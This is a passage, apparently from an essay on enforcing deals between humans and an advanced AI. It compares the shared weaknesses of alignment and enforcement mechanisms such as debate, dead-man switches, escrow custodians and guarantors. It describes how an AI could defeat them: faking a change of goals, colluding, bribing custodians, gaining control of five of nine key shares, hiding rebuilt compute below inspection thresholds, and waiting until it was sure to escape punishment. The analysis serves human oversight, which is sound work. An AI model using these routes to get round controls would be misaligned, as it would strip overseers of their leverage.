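Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven methods of making AI systems safe to see which weaknesses they share. The three that are easiest to add to current training share nearly all of theirs. For example, all three depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce, and an AI that pretends to share its makers' goals could undermine all three. Two other methods complement each other better. In one, AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive AI but fails if the debaters collude. The other changes how a model represents concepts such as honesty, so collusion isn't a problem, but an AI that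 learned early on to deceive might get past this method. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it doesn't cover ways of enforcing deals, but it suggests choosing mechanisms with different weaknesses, even if one of them is less reliable on its own.

Shared weaknesses matter less if the AI doesn't know about them. Suppose the AI gives up 1 unit a year by keeping the deal, and would lose 2 units a year by breaking it for each of the three mechanisms that works. If each mechanism has a 40% chance of working, it adds 0.8 units to the expected penalty. One mechanism isn't enough to deter the AI, but three bring the expected penalty to 2.4 units, even if they always work or fail together. Once the AI discovers that all three will fail, the expected penalty drops to zero. So humans benefit from keeping the AI uncertain, but an AI that keeps learning is likely to become less uncertain.

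### What would defeat each mechanism

Negotiators could start from the events that might defeat a mechanism, and check that no single event would defeat everything they had chosen.

| What happens | What it would probably defeat | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| The AI no longer needs anything from humans | Reputation with humans, escrowed supplies | Dead-man switch, guarantor, the AI's own commitment |
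| The AI finds flaws that the designers missed | Dead-man switch, escrow, a guarantor that humans built | An independent guarantor, a genuine change in the AI's goals |
| The AI bribes or threatens whoever must act | Escrow custodians, guarantor | An automatic switch, the AI's own commitment |
| The AI's goals drift as it improves itself | Honourable character, the AI's own commitment | Dead-man switch, escrow, guarantor |
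| The AI decides that nobody is testing it | Unseen observers | Everything else |

The most promising pair is a dead-man switch and a change in the AI's goals. If people build the switch themselves, it doesn't depend on the AI's sincerity. A genuine change of goals doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more powerful. Escrow would also help in the early years, because custodians can correct a mistake by releasing what they withheld. A guarantor would add most if a separate group built it using different methods.

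But the failures of the switch and the goal change aren't independent. Only an AI that has faked the goal change has reason to look for flaws in the switch, so the switch faces its hardest test when humans need it. If inspection leaves a 20% chance that the change was fake, and the switch eventually stops working, the long-run chance of a breach is at least 20%. More switches would delay the breach, but they wouldn't reduce that chance unless humans used the extra time to inspect the AI again while it still feared punishment.

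### Signs that a deal is failing

Most of these mechanisms share four warning signs: the AI asks to renegotiate, restricts what inspectors can see, replaces custodians with ones it prefers, or rebuilds assets it had given up. Each can have an innocent explanation, such as a custodian's retirement. While humans can still build a rival, they can respond to any of these signs by refusing to dismantle anything more until the AI has fixed the problem. After that, their options differ.

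Humans can refuse an AI's request to renegotiate, but refusing achieves nothing if the AI can impose the new terms without a penalty. The original deal could forbid any reduction in the basic human claim, so that a guarantor would know which side to take.

**Narrower inspection** is a sign humans can still act on if custodians hold something the AI wants. The deal could automatically stop the next instalment whenever inspectors missed a visit, so no one would have to prove that the AI was hiding something.

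**Replacement of custodians** is also worth acting on, but only early. In a five-of-nine scheme, as long as the AI controls no more than four custodians, the others can lock the asset away for good by destroying their shares. Once it controls five, they can't stop it.

If the AI builds its own replacements for the assets held in escrow, humans will probably notice too late for escrow to help, because the AI will no longer need those assets. A guarantor about as strong as the AI might still respond.

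Rebuilding may also get harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of international agreements to limit AI development, defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of computing power at which a policy stops working. Suppose inspectors can find any hidden site with at least 10,000 chips, and the AI would need 100,000 to replace what it gave up. If the number it needs halves every year, after four years it would need only 6,250, and inspectors would miss a site of that size.

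Once humans have lost their leverage, they could still do something about narrower inspection and the first few replaced custodians, but they could do little by themselves about renegotiation or rebuilt assets. A patient AI might also show none of these signs until it was sure it would escape punishment.
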